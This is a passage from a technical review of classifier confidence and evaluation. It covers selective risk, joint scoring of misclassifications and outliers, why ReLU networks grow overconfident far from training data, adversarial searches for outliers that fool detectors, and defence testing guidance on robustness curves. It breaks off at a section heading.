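For a limit of 5%, this is about 0.087. If a stricter threshold accepted 70% of ordinary photographs, with 1% errors, and 10% of bicycles, the proportion could be as high as 0.228. But the classifier would then decline 30% of ordinary photographs instead of 10%. If the error rate on ordinary photographs is above the limit, removing every outlier would not be enough to meet it.

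Under covariate shift, the classifier labels some accepted outliers correctly, so the $b$ in the numerator must be multiplied by the error rate among accepted outliers. The $b$ in the denominator stays the same.

### Scoring errors and outliers together

The formula counts a confident mistake on a cat and a confident answer about a bicycle as the same kind of failure, but most benchmarks don't. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that benchmarks should, because most papers on detecting outliers state the same goal as papers on detecting mistakes, which is to stop a classifier from failing silently.

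Their argument has three main parts. First, an outlier benchmark rewards a method for accepting every ordinary input, including those the classifier gets wrong. Second, under covariate shift it is unclear which inputs should count as outliers. If a classifier correctly recognises an ape of an unfamiliar breed, there is little reason to reject the answer. Third, measuring AUROC between right and wrong answers doesn't solve the problem, since some methods change the classifier itself, and AUROC can rise when a classifier gets worse.

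They therefore propose judging each classifier together with its confidence score, by the failures the pair lets through under many kinds of shift. Their benchmark covers six main datasets, with ordinary test images, corruptions, new subtypes or sources of known classes, and new classes. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better) for some of the methods on convolutional networks.

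| Confidence score | Wildlife, ordinary | Wildlife, shifted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100 with new classes from TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 62.3 | 69.5 | 289 | 321 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout passes | 52.6 | 65.9 | 269 | 318 |
| ConfidNet, which learns to predict the true class's probability | 143 | 144 | 290 | 285 |
| DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence | 95.8 | 100 | 327 | 338 |
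| Largest class score before softmax | 90.2 | 87.8 | 312 | 270 |

Softmax confidence, with or without dropout, ranked at or near the top on most ordinary and covariate-shifted images. Methods designed for outliers did best mainly when the new classes were very different from the known ones. No specialised method beat softmax across the whole range, but some did on particular datasets. On tissue images from familiar hospitals, for example, DeepGamblers scored 4.1 and plain softmax scored 10.1 (lower is better), though results on those images varied a lot between training runs.

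The comparison between ConfidNet and dropout supports the argument for joint scoring. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the better AUROC for detecting mistakes, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the better AURC. Scoring only the detection of mistakes would have favoured ConfidNet, despite its worse overall result.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax look worse than it is. Computers often store confidence as a 32-bit number, which rounds values very close to 1 up to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of one transformer's answers, and using 64-bit numbers raised its AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%. Some published gains over softmax may therefore come from rounding in the softmax scores.

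Three of the four authors who chose AURC later worked with Traub on the paper that recommends replacing it, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. The argument for counting all failures together doesn't depend on AURC.

There are still good reasons to measure outlier detection separately. Jaeger and colleagues accept it for anomaly detection without a classification task, where there are no misclassifications to count. Even in their own tests on new classes, they leave out the classifier's mistakes on ordinary inputs to keep the focus on the outliers. Misclassified ordinary inputs and undetected outliers may also need different fixes. A classifier that confuses cats with dogs needs better training on those classes, while one that keeps receiving images of bicycles may need a new class.

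The strongest reason is that any joint score applies to only one proportion of outliers, which the tester often has to guess. We can compare the earlier classifier with another that also accepts 90% of ordinary inputs.

| Errors among accepted ordinary inputs | Outliers accepted | Risk at π = 0 | Risk at π = 0.1 | Risk at π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 30% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| 4.3% | 10% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 13.9% |

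A joint test with 10% outliers would give them the same score, although the first is much better when outliers are rare and the second is much better when they are common. Testers can avoid this by measuring $a$, $e$ and $b$ separately and then calculating the selective risk for each π they expect. The final evaluation still includes every failure, as Jaeger and colleagues rightly argue it should.

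### Two scores and two thresholds

Because the two failures are measured separately, it may also help to use a separate score for each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, let the classifier answer only if one score indicates that the input is ordinary enough and another indicates that the answer is likely to be right. They propose two measures for such systems.

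DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring") combines precision, the share of accepted inputs that are ordinary and correctly classified, with recall, the share of all ordinary inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly:

$$\text{DS-F1}=\max_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The maximum is over every pair of thresholds. Precision is 1 minus selective risk, so DS-F1 depends on π. For the same classifier at the thresholds in the earlier bicycle example, the fraction is 0.91 when 10% of inputs are outliers and 0.80 when half are.

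DS-AURC is the average, across coverage levels, of the lowest selective risk that any pair of thresholds achieves. Coverage here means the share of *ordinary* inputs accepted, $a$ in the formula above. At π = 0.5, the bicycle example has a coverage of 90% by this definition and 60% by the usual one, so curves that use different definitions aren't directly comparable.

Li and colleagues combined softmax confidence with various outlier scores. The table shows the AURC for confidence alone and the best DS-AURC among the combinations, both multiplied by 1,000. Outliers count as near if they resemble the known classes and far otherwise.

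| Ordinary images and network | Outliers | Confidence alone | Best pair of scores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Near | 202.6 | 196.5 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Far | 368.1 | 313.1 | 15% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | Near | 241.4 | 226.2 | 6% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | Far | 98.2 | 77.3 | 21% |

A second score helped much more with far outliers than with near ones. The near and far rows are not otherwise directly comparable, because the score also depends on how many outliers each set contains.

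The best pair of thresholds was guaranteed to do at least as well as the best single threshold on the same data, because a system with two thresholds can always set one so low that it has no effect. Both measures also use thresholds chosen with the test answers, which a system in use wouldn't have.

In a fairer experiment, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 images as outliers, then tested them on a different set of outliers, handwritten digits. ReAct is the outlier score, and the figures are F1 scores in per cent.

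| Scores used | Thresholds chosen on validation data | Best possible thresholds on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still helped, but only by 1.1 points over ReAct alone. The two-score system lost 5.9 points because its thresholds were poorly chosen. ReAct alone with the right threshold would have beaten both scores with the thresholds chosen on the validation data. The confidence threshold chosen on that data was 0.93, but the best value with the digits was 0.37. This is a single experiment, but it suggests that finding a threshold that suits the outliers in use can matter more than adding a second score.

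The joint measures don't always show which classifier is better either, because their ranking can change with the outlier score and the outliers used. Li and colleagues compared standard training with CutMix, which trains on images containing patches of other images. CutMix was better at detecting digits as outliers but worse at ranking its correct predictions above its mistakes. With one outlier score, standard training did better on both joint measures. With a nearest-neighbour outlier score, CutMix had a higher DS-F1 on far outliers (59.8 against 58.3) but was still behind on near ones.

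Better training may help more than an extra score when outliers resemble known classes. SURE+, a training recipe that Li and colleagues assembled from several existing techniques, reduced the CIFAR-100 figure for near outliers from 202 to 173 using softmax confidence alone. The best extra score reduced it only to 196. Part of SURE+'s gain comes from higher accuracy on ordinary images, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, rather than from better recognition of outliers.

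## Regions where a classifier is confident and wrong

A failure region is a set of inputs or test conditions in which a classifier is often wrong while its confidence stays high. To use this definition, a tester has to choose two numbers, such as an error rate of at least 50% and a mean confidence of at least 90%. A set $R$ is then a failure region if

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid R)\ge 0.5\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[c\mid R]\ge 0.9$$

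where $c$ is confidence. In any such set, mean confidence exceeds accuracy by at least 40 points. The tester must also be able to describe $R$ without looking at the answers, for example as "photographs rotated by 90° in dim light". Otherwise anyone could gather up a classifier's confident mistakes and call the collection a region.

The term "failure region" has several meanings. On a plot, it is an area, such as the corner that holds confident answers on unusual inputs, and those inputs may have nothing in common except their scores. In a test report, it is usually a set of conditions, such as thick fog, that someone can reproduce or avoid. In theoretical work, it is a set of points in input space, the space of all possible pixel values, and nobody will ever test most of those points. A proof that such regions exist in input space therefore doesn't imply that any camera will produce an image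 from one.

### Confidence plotted against an outlier score

A scatter plot can show a classifier's confident answers on unusual inputs. Each point is one input, with confidence on the horizontal axis and an outlier score, such as distance from the training data, on the vertical axis. A cut-off on each axis divides the plot into quadrants.

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High outlier score** | Unusual input, and the classifier is unsure | Unusual input, but the classifier is confident: a suspected failure |
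| **Low outlier score** | Familiar-looking input that could belong to more than one class | Familiar-looking input with a confident answer, usually right |

One ready-made version is aaanalysis' *ReliabilityModelPlot.trust_map*, a Python function whose documentation describes a confident point above the outlier cut-off as an untrustworthy extrapolation. The function colours points by whether the software classes them as reliable, which requires no labels. When labels are available, colouring points by whether the answer was right is better, because the quadrants alone don't show this. A confident answer may be correct on a cartoon cat or wrong on a familiar-looking photograph.

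Suppose a test set has 900 ordinary photographs and 100 photographs of bicycles, and the animal classifier is confident on 80 of the bicycles. The outlier cut-off lets 95% of ordinary photographs pass as familiar. The table shows the effect of lowering the cut-off so that only 90% pass.

| Ordinary photographs that pass | Confident bicycles flagged as unusual | Confident bicycles that pass as familiar | Confident ordinary photographs flagged |
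|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 75 | 5 | 80 |

The lower cut-off catches 15 more bicycles but also produces 40 more false alarms. Raising the confidence cut-off, say from 0.9 to 0.99, moves points from the right half of the plot to the left, so the suspect quadrant looks emptier even though the classifier's answers haven't changed. A system that acts on every answer above 0.9 would still make the same mistakes, so the confidence cut-off on the plot should match the one the system uses.

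The choice of outlier score matters at least as much as the cut-offs. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) excluded trucks from the known CIFAR-10 classes and compared a classifier's answers with a second model's estimate of each image's likelihood. The classifier was rarely confident in a wrong class. When it was, as with one of the trucks, the likelihood was much lower than for confident right answers, so the plot would have exposed the mistake. But likelihood can also fail badly. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested two likelihood models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Both nearly always gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs, with AUROCs of 0.07 and 0.08. A plot that used either score would place confident answers about house numbers among the safe ones.

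### Errors at 99% confidence

Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, proposed E99, the error rate among answers with a confidence of at least 99%. This is the selective risk at a threshold of 0.99, and it should be below 1% for a calibrated classifier.

One study tested classifiers on unfamiliar examples of known classes. It trained a network to recognise gender from faces of people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on younger and older people. For the cat-or-dog task, it left some breeds out of training, and for the animal task, it left out some kinds of mammal, bird, fish, and reptile or amphibian.

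| Task | Familiar examples | Unfamiliar examples | Unfamiliar, after temperature scaling | Unfamiliar, ensemble of ten scaled networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.47% | 6.02% | 2.32% | 1.00% |
| Cat or dog | 0.39% | 5.25% | 2.21% | 1.31% |
| Animal group | 1.34% | 8.70% | 2.57% | 1.33% |

On the gender task, an answer with 99% confidence was about 13 times as likely to be wrong for an unfamiliar age group as for a familiar one. The gap was much smaller (0.22% against 0.55%) on a fourth task, where the unfamiliar photographs came from a second collection gathered in much the same way as the first.

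A classifier can improve its E99 by giving fewer answers with at least 99% confidence, without making fewer mistakes. One of Li and Hoiem's methods, which trains a single network to imitate an ensemble on extra unlabelled images, cut E99 on unfamiliar faces to 0.12%, but its overall error on those faces was 15.3%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 14.7%. Its mistakes had mostly dropped below 99% confidence, which helps only if the system treats those answers differently. Testers should therefore report how many answers reach 99% alongside E99. E99 also doesn't show where the confident mistakes are, whereas a trust matrix at least shows which classes they involve.

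### Why confidence can grow with distance

The simplest reason failure regions exist is that the training loss doesn't constrain confidence on inputs unlike the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the stronger result that, for a large family of networks, confidence tends to 1 as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

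A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof is based on how the class scores change as an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$.

1. Every ReLU in the network is either on or off for a given input. While the pattern of on and off stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so the scores have the form $Vx+a$, with one row of $V$ for each class. Convolutions, skip connections and the usual kinds of pooling don't change this.
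2. A network has finitely many units, so there are finitely many patterns. They divide input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and each region is convex, which means that a straight line that leaves it can't come back.
3. The line from the origin through $x$ can therefore change region only a limited number of times. Beyond some distance it stays in one region for good.
4. Assume that no two rows of $V$ are identical in that region. Then, for almost every direction, one class has a steeper slope than all the others. Call it $k$.
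5. The lead of class $k$ over any other class $l$ is $\alpha\,(v_k-v_l)\cdot x+a_k-a_l$, which grows without limit. The confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne k}e^{-[\alpha (v_k-v_l)\cdot x+a_k-a_l]}}$$

and every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero, so confidence tends to 1.

For example, suppose that along some direction the animal classifier's scores are $0.5\alpha$ for cat, $0.2\alpha+2$ for chicken and $0.1\alpha+1$ for dog.

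| α | Cat | Chicken | Dog | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | Chicken | 0.66 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 | Cat | 0.71 |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 3 | Cat | 0.98 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | Cat | 0.99995 |

The only assumption about the trained weights is that no two rows are identical, which Hein and colleagues reasonably consider very weak. Temperature scaling only delays the effect, because it divides the scores by a constant. With a temperature of 5, the cat's lead over the chicken would reach the value it has at $\alpha=40$ without scaling at about $\alpha=173$.

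The theorem concerns confidence, not correctness, but an input far enough from the training data will usually belong to none of the classes, so any answer is wrong. The theorem also doesn't apply to every classifier. A radial basis function network, for example, computes its scores from bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, these functions shrink towards zero, so the scores become equal and confidence falls to its minimum.

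### Real inputs are bounded

Pixel brightness has a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues concede that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, and they tested whether the construction still works. They took random noise, scaled it up until an ordinarily trained network gave 99.9% confidence, and then moved the result back into the valid range. On four datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images still got more than 95% confidence.

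This shows that images in the valid range can produce unjustified confidence, but these images are unusual. The median scaling factor for the CIFAR-10 network was 8.1. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it at the maximum pixel value leaves about 88% of the values at that maximum, so the image is nearly white. Few systems will receive many such images, except perhaps from a badly overexposed camera.

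On more natural inputs, confidence often falls with distance. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on shifted versions, including sketches, corrupted photographs and reviews by new users. As the shift grew, the outputs tended to approach the best constant prediction, meaning the best single output for a network that ignored its input. For a classifier, that output is the class frequencies in the training data, which normally means low confidence. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs matching the network's learned weights poorly, so that the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constant offsets dominate. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* describes a small network that was trained on three classes of digits and reliably gave low confidence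 to pictures of clothing.

The two results are compatible because Hein and colleagues let the input grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs of limited size. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Images altered to mislead a digit classifier produced stronger internal signals and outputs further from the constant than ordinary digits did. Speckled noise had a similar effect in a network that estimates age from faces, and the estimated ages went up. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

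Their trend is also an average, and it doesn't show that confidence falls enough to match accuracy. Confidence can move towards the class frequencies and still be far higher than accuracy, as it was under simulated cloud. The boundedness objection therefore holds against the guarantee but doesn't remove the worry behind it. For realistic images, failure regions are likely to be exceptions that a tester has to look for, rather than everything beyond a certain distance.

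### Networks that are not linear in pieces

Many current networks, including most transformers, replace the ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU, so the first step of the proof fails. This makes little difference far from the data, because a GELU unit is almost linear for large positive inputs and almost zero for large negative ones, much like a ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) concludes that GELU networks have the same unbounded growth as ReLU networks, although within a limited range its small GELU network followed the true curve better than the alternatives did.

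Layer normalization, which transformers also use, is a better reason to doubt that the theorem carries over. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying an input by ten multiplies the values, their mean and their standard deviation by about ten, so the result hardly changes. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. In their experiments with ordinary small networks, outputs also levelled off with the layer but kept growing without it.

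A classifier with bounded scores can still be highly confident. If no class can lead another by more than 10 points, the animal classifier's confidence can still reach 0.9999. Ziomek and colleagues also show that the bound depends on how training proceeds, since some networks with layer normalization fit the training data perfectly and still have unbounded outputs. Classifiers normally train with the log loss rather than squared error, so the result suggests that their scores may be bounded but doesn't guarantee it.

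Another approach keeps the ReLUs and treats the weights as uncertain. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that doing this for the last layer alone is enough to control confidence far from the data. A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), found that such networks can still be overconfident because their uncertainty may grow no faster than the gap between the class scores. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one class's score exceeds the other's by an amount with mean 3α and standard deviation α at distance α. The mean is always three standard deviations above zero, so confidence tends to 99.9% as α grows. Kristiadi and colleagues add a component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The mean then becomes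 small compared with the standard deviation, and confidence tends to 50%.

Using several networks doesn't fully solve the problem either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extends the ReLU result to methods that combine several ReLU networks, and finds that their uncertainty scores settle at fixed values far from the data. As with any ensemble, those values indicate uncertainty only if the networks disagree.

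### Detectors miss different outliers

The proofs concern inputs that are far from all the training data, but an outlier can also lie between two classes or just outside one of them. *Are All Outliers Alike?* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses three questions to sort outliers into five types. Is the input far from the training data, or could it be confused between classes? If it is far, is it far from the training data as a whole or only from particular classes? Does it depart along a direction in which the data vary a lot, or one in which they hardly vary? The examples here apply the five types to the animal classifier.

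| Type | Position | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far from all the training data | Random noise |
| 2 | Within the overall spread of the data, but far from every class | A bicycle photographed on a lawn |
| 3 | Near the boundary between two classes | A fox that looks half cat, half dog |
| 4 | Far from its nearest class, along a direction in which that class varies a lot | A cat much larger in the frame than any in training |
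| 5 | Slightly off its nearest class, along a direction in which that class hardly varies | A cat with a faint tint that no training photograph has |

Kaur and colleagues trained a small network on two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class, to show that different detectors miss different types of outliers. They added three clusters of outliers: one far from all the data, one away from each class but inside the overall spread, and one near the boundary between the classes. They set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary points and counted the outliers it rejected.

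| Detector | Clusters it missed | Outliers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from all the training data | Inside the spread; near the boundary | 39.1% |
| Softmax confidence | Far from all the data | 60.9% |
| Error in rebuilding the input from each class's main directions of variation | Near the boundary | 80.9% |
| Disagreement among the labels of the nearest neighbours | Far from all the data; inside the spread | 15.0% |

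Softmax confidence missed the far cluster, as expected from the theorem. The share was 15.0% with neighbour disagreement alone. Adding distance raised it to 54.1%, then adding reconstruction error raised it to 95.9%, and adding confidence to 99.5%.

These clusters were easy to separate because Kaur and colleagues placed them to illustrate the taxonomy. On real images, the advantage of a combined detector was less consistent. For a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as outliers, a similar combination rejected 85.9% of the outliers, compared with 72.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 44.7% for confidence. For a network trained on house numbers, with ImageNet photographs as outliers, Mahalanobis distance alone did slightly better than the combination (99.9% against 98.0%).

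The half-moon results also affect how to read the quadrant plot. If the vertical axis shows distance from all the training data, a bicycle on a lawn may score as close to that data, and a confident answer about it will then be plotted with the safe answers. It therefore makes sense to draw the plot with two or three unrelated outlier scores before concluding that the suspect quadrant is nearly empty.

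### A safe average with a failure region inside it

A curve that averages over conditions can hide a small region where the classifier fails. Suppose a tester darkens photographs to four levels and rotates them to 20 angles at each level. The classifier is perfectly calibrated at 19 of the angles. At 90°, it fails as the pictures get darker, but its confidence is the same as at the other angles.

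| Darkness level | Mean confidence | Accuracy, average over all angles | Accuracy at the other 19 angles | Accuracy at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96.0% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 95% | 93.0% | 95% | 55% |
| 3 | 94% | 89.5% | 94% | 4% |
| 4 | 92% | 87.4% | 92% | 0% |

On the average curve, the classifier becomes overconfident by less than 5 points, which many testers would accept. At level 3 and 90°, however, it is wrong 96% of the time with 94% confidence. This failure affects one dark photograph in 20 if the angles are equally common, but every dark photograph if the camera is mounted sideways.

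Plotting the worst condition at each level next to the average would have exposed the problem, as would a heat map of confidence minus accuracy with darkness on one axis and angle on the other. Each cell of the heat map needs enough photographs, because the worst of many cells with few photographs will look bad by chance alone.

### Sampling, grids and worst-case search

The tester in that example knew which conditions to vary. When the tester doesn't know this, the simplest method is to draw inputs at random from the expected stream and look for groups of confident mistakes. This works for common regions but is slow for rare ones. If a region makes up a share $p$ of the inputs, $n$ random inputs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a region that contains one input in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 labelled inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, and a single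 mistake is hardly enough to identify a region.

A grid tests every combination of the settings chosen for each condition, so it covers rare combinations as thoroughly as common ones. But its size multiplies with each added condition. Five conditions with ten settings each make 100,000 combinations, and the grid can still miss a narrow region of confident errors between two settings.

A worst-case search, which uses each result to choose the next input, can find overconfident predictions that random sampling misses. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about random noise, and on new noise images its mean confidence was 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. They then searched near each noise image for the image that produced the highest confidence, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean confidence on the images they found was 98.5%.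 Training on the results of such searches reduced this to 11.2%. Compared with ordinary training, it also cut mean confidence on photographs of house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%, but it made little difference on photographs more like the training images, such as those in CIFAR-100, where mean confidence was 76.4% with either kind of training.

Searches that alter individual pixels tend to find images that no camera would produce. Evaluation via Generation (EvG), a method by Yoon and colleagues, instead searches within a family of plausible outliers. It tests outlier detectors, several of which use the classifier's softmax confidence. When one of these confidence-based detectors misses an outlier, the classifier has confidently assigned that outlier to a known class.

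1. Choose a set of outliers, such as photographs of house numbers for a classifier that knows only the CIFAR-10 classes.
2. Define a family of variations controlled by a few numbers. Yoon and colleagues used geometric changes such as rotation and scaling (five numbers), colour changes (four numbers), and an image generator trained on the outliers (64 numbers).
3. Start from a random setting, make the image and record its outlier score $f$.
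4. Propose a small change to the setting. Accept it if the score falls, which means that the image looks more ordinary to the detector. If the score rises, accept it with a probability that shrinks as the rise gets larger. These occasional steps in the wrong direction stop the search from getting stuck.
5. After 2,000 steps, keep the image with the lowest score. Repeat from 5,000 starting points.

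This procedure draws settings $z$ with probability proportional to $e^{-f(g(z))/T}$, where $g$ generates the image from $z$ and the constant $T$ controls how strongly the search favours low scores. The table gives the AUROC of some of the detectors for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. CSI and Outlier Exposure are trained in special ways, and GOOD has guarantees against small pixel changes.

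| Detector | Unaltered house numbers | Worst geometric change | Worst colour change | Worst generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 |

The first three detectors look equally good in the usual test but perform very differently after the search. GOOD's protection against small pixel changes helped little against rotation and scaling. CSI did best on house numbers, probably because its training uses similar geometric and colour changes, but its AUROC fell to 0.484 when the outliers were generated faces.

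The failures often shared features, which suggests regions of failure and not just isolated images. The Mahalanobis detector accepted pink and cyan images, and the SSD detector repeatedly accepted faces of blond white women. Images that misled one detector often misled others of similar design. Outlier Exposure and CSI, which work quite differently, caught each other's worst failures. This agrees with the half-moon experiment and is a good reason to combine detectors that work in different ways.

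Each image in the last three columns is the most misleading of up to 2,000 attempts, and such images may be very rare in use, so a worst-case AUROC is not a failure rate. A tester can check whether a misleading image belongs to a sizeable region by varying the image's settings slightly in many random ways and counting how many of the new images are also misleading.

### Search with diffusion models

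The image generators in EvG made 32-by-32-pixel images. More recent searches use diffusion models, which make detailed images by removing noise step by step. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) sorts diffusion-based attacks on image classifiers into four families. In one, the attacker converts an ordinary image into the diffusion model's internal representation, calculates which changes to that representation would increase the classifier's error, and generates a new image from the altered version. Extra terms in the calculation keep the new image's structure close to the original's.

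*You Only Look One Step* (2025) reduces the computation by taking a shortcut through the diffusion model's many steps. One test started with 100 generated images for each of 13 ImageNet classes and dropped those that a ResNet-50 already misclassified, which left 1,179. After small changes to these images' codes, the ResNet-50 misclassified most of them. It had misclassified about 9% of the original 1,300 images before any search, so ordinary sampling from the same generator would have shown a much lower error rate.

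*NatADiff* (2025) steers the diffusion model towards natural-looking images that show one thing but that the classifier labels as another, such as a tiger that a ResNet-50 labels as toilet paper. During the search, it also runs the classifier on altered copies of the image. Fine pixel patterns are less likely to mislead the classifier on every copy, so the search has to change the visible content instead. The resulting mistakes are more useful to a tester because a person can look at several of them and guess what they have in common.

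For new classes, a tester could use Dream-OOD. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) uses it to generate photo-realistic outliers near the edge of the known classes, then trains the classifier to be less confident on them. The same images could serve as a test if the classifier hasn't trained on them.

Any search that rewards wrong answers can produce images that no longer show the intended subject. If an image meant to show a tiger actually shows something like a roll of toilet paper, the classifier is right and the intended label is wrong, so someone has to look at the images before counting them as mistakes. The tester should also record the classifier's confidence in each answer, because a search for misclassified images may stop just past the boundary between two classes, where the classifier is wrong but unsure.

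## Use of the plots in testing and evaluation

Testers use these plots to decide whether to accept a classifier, restrict it to certain conditions or reject it. The decision depends on how many errors the user can tolerate, how many inputs the tester can label, and whether anyone will notice when conditions in use become worse than the ones tested.

### Robustness curves as a requirement

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the US government, set out a procedure for military testers in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021). The report recommends that the Defense Department encourage robustness curves and, where appropriate, require them. These curves plot a model's error rate against the severity of changes to its inputs, with a line at the highest acceptable error rate. The report advises testers to prefer the model whose curve crosses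 that line at a greater severity, even if it makes slightly more errors on unaltered inputs.

Testers should also report both average and worst-case results. For the average, they apply random changes such as sensor noise. For the worst case, they search for the most damaging change to each input, as in the searches for failure regions. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* encourages worst-case testing even where nobody is likely to tamper with the inputs, because the search may reveal weaknesses that random changes miss. The paper treats the worst-case curve as a lower bound on robustness, but that is true only if the search finds the most damaging change, and a weak search makes a model look safer than it is.

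A contractor who has seen the test data can tune a model to it, so testers shouldn't reuse a test set that they have handed over. They can instead send the inputs without labels and score the answers themselves. Where possible, they should also vary the conditions being recorded, not just edit the recording. For a speech model, someone could repeat a phrase while the background noise gets louder. This costs more than adding noise to an audio file but is easier to relate to real use. It may also be reasonable to set a higher error limit for data from an entirely new sensor than for slightly altered inputs.

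The curves that illustrate this advice were sketched rather than measured, so the preference for the more tolerant model is based on argument. That preference makes sense when nobody knows how bad conditions will get, but it can lead to the wrong choice when the user does know.

### Adding confidence to the curves

The Lincoln Laboratory curves show performance but not confidence, and the advice excludes outlier detection. A performance curve is enough for a system that acts on every answer, because confidence has no effect on its error rate. But many systems pass low-confidence answers to a person or a backup system, so two models with the same error curve can perform very differently in them. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 of 100 photographs taken in thick fog, and the system accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence.

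| Model | Answers accepted | Mistakes among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls in fog | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Confidence stays high in fog | 95 | 18 | 19% |

The two models have the same point on the performance curve, but one lets through nine times as many mistakes.

Confidence is harder to use as a formal requirement than an error rate, because a model can meet a calibration target by being equally unsure about every input. Confidence also changes whenever the developer recalibrates the model, so the calibration curve may soon be out of date. However, measuring confidence takes almost no extra work, because it uses the same test run and labels as the error rate. A sensible compromise is to set the formal limits on selective risk and coverage, at the threshold the system will use, and to keep the calibration curve for diagnosing problems.

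### Brittleness and worst cases

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Some models have hundreds of millions of parameters with no obvious meaning, and small changes in the input can sharply change the output, which the department calls brittleness. Brittleness also makes failures hard to reproduce, because testers may be unable to recreate an input exactly.

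Engineers can define an aircraft's operating range by altitude and speed, and they know from physics to expect abrupt changes near the speed of sound. For most machine learning models, no comparable theory predicts where performance will change abruptly. The Department of Defense warns that a model may perform badly at points scattered throughout its operating range instead of at the edges. Standard experimental designs test a few points and assume smooth behaviour between them, so they tend to make these models look more predictable than they are. Testers should therefore measure average performance and search separately for the worst cases.

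The warning applies more to single answers than to average curves. A classifier may switch its answer for one photograph from cat to dog after a tiny change to the image, but its error rate over a thousand photographs usually changes gradually. Exceptions include the collapse of Qwen2-VL's accuracy between two neighbouring levels of darkness. Testing extra levels is therefore worthwhile wherever a curve drops steeply or comes close to the error limit.

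The quantity on the vertical axis matters too. In a hypothetical example from the guidebook, a contractor has an incentive to detect chemical attacks and builds a detector that raises so many false alarms that it may be useless on actual missions. A tester would need separate curves for missed attacks and false alarms, or a single curve that combines the two with weights.

The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance for models that perform well on average but sometimes fail badly. A less capable but more dependable model runs alongside the main one, and a decision module chooses which output to use. The module may check whether the input lies outside the range seen in training, or whether a tiny change to the input would alter the answer. The first check is a form of outlier detection, so testers who use this arrangement must include it in their scope.

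With runtime assurance, testers must also check whether the module detects unreliable answers in time, whether switching between the models works, and whether the backup handles the inputs it receives. Those inputs will be mostly difficult, so the backup's accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to its accuracy as a backup. If the backup is a person, fatigue and response time matter as well.

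### What the department's tools compute

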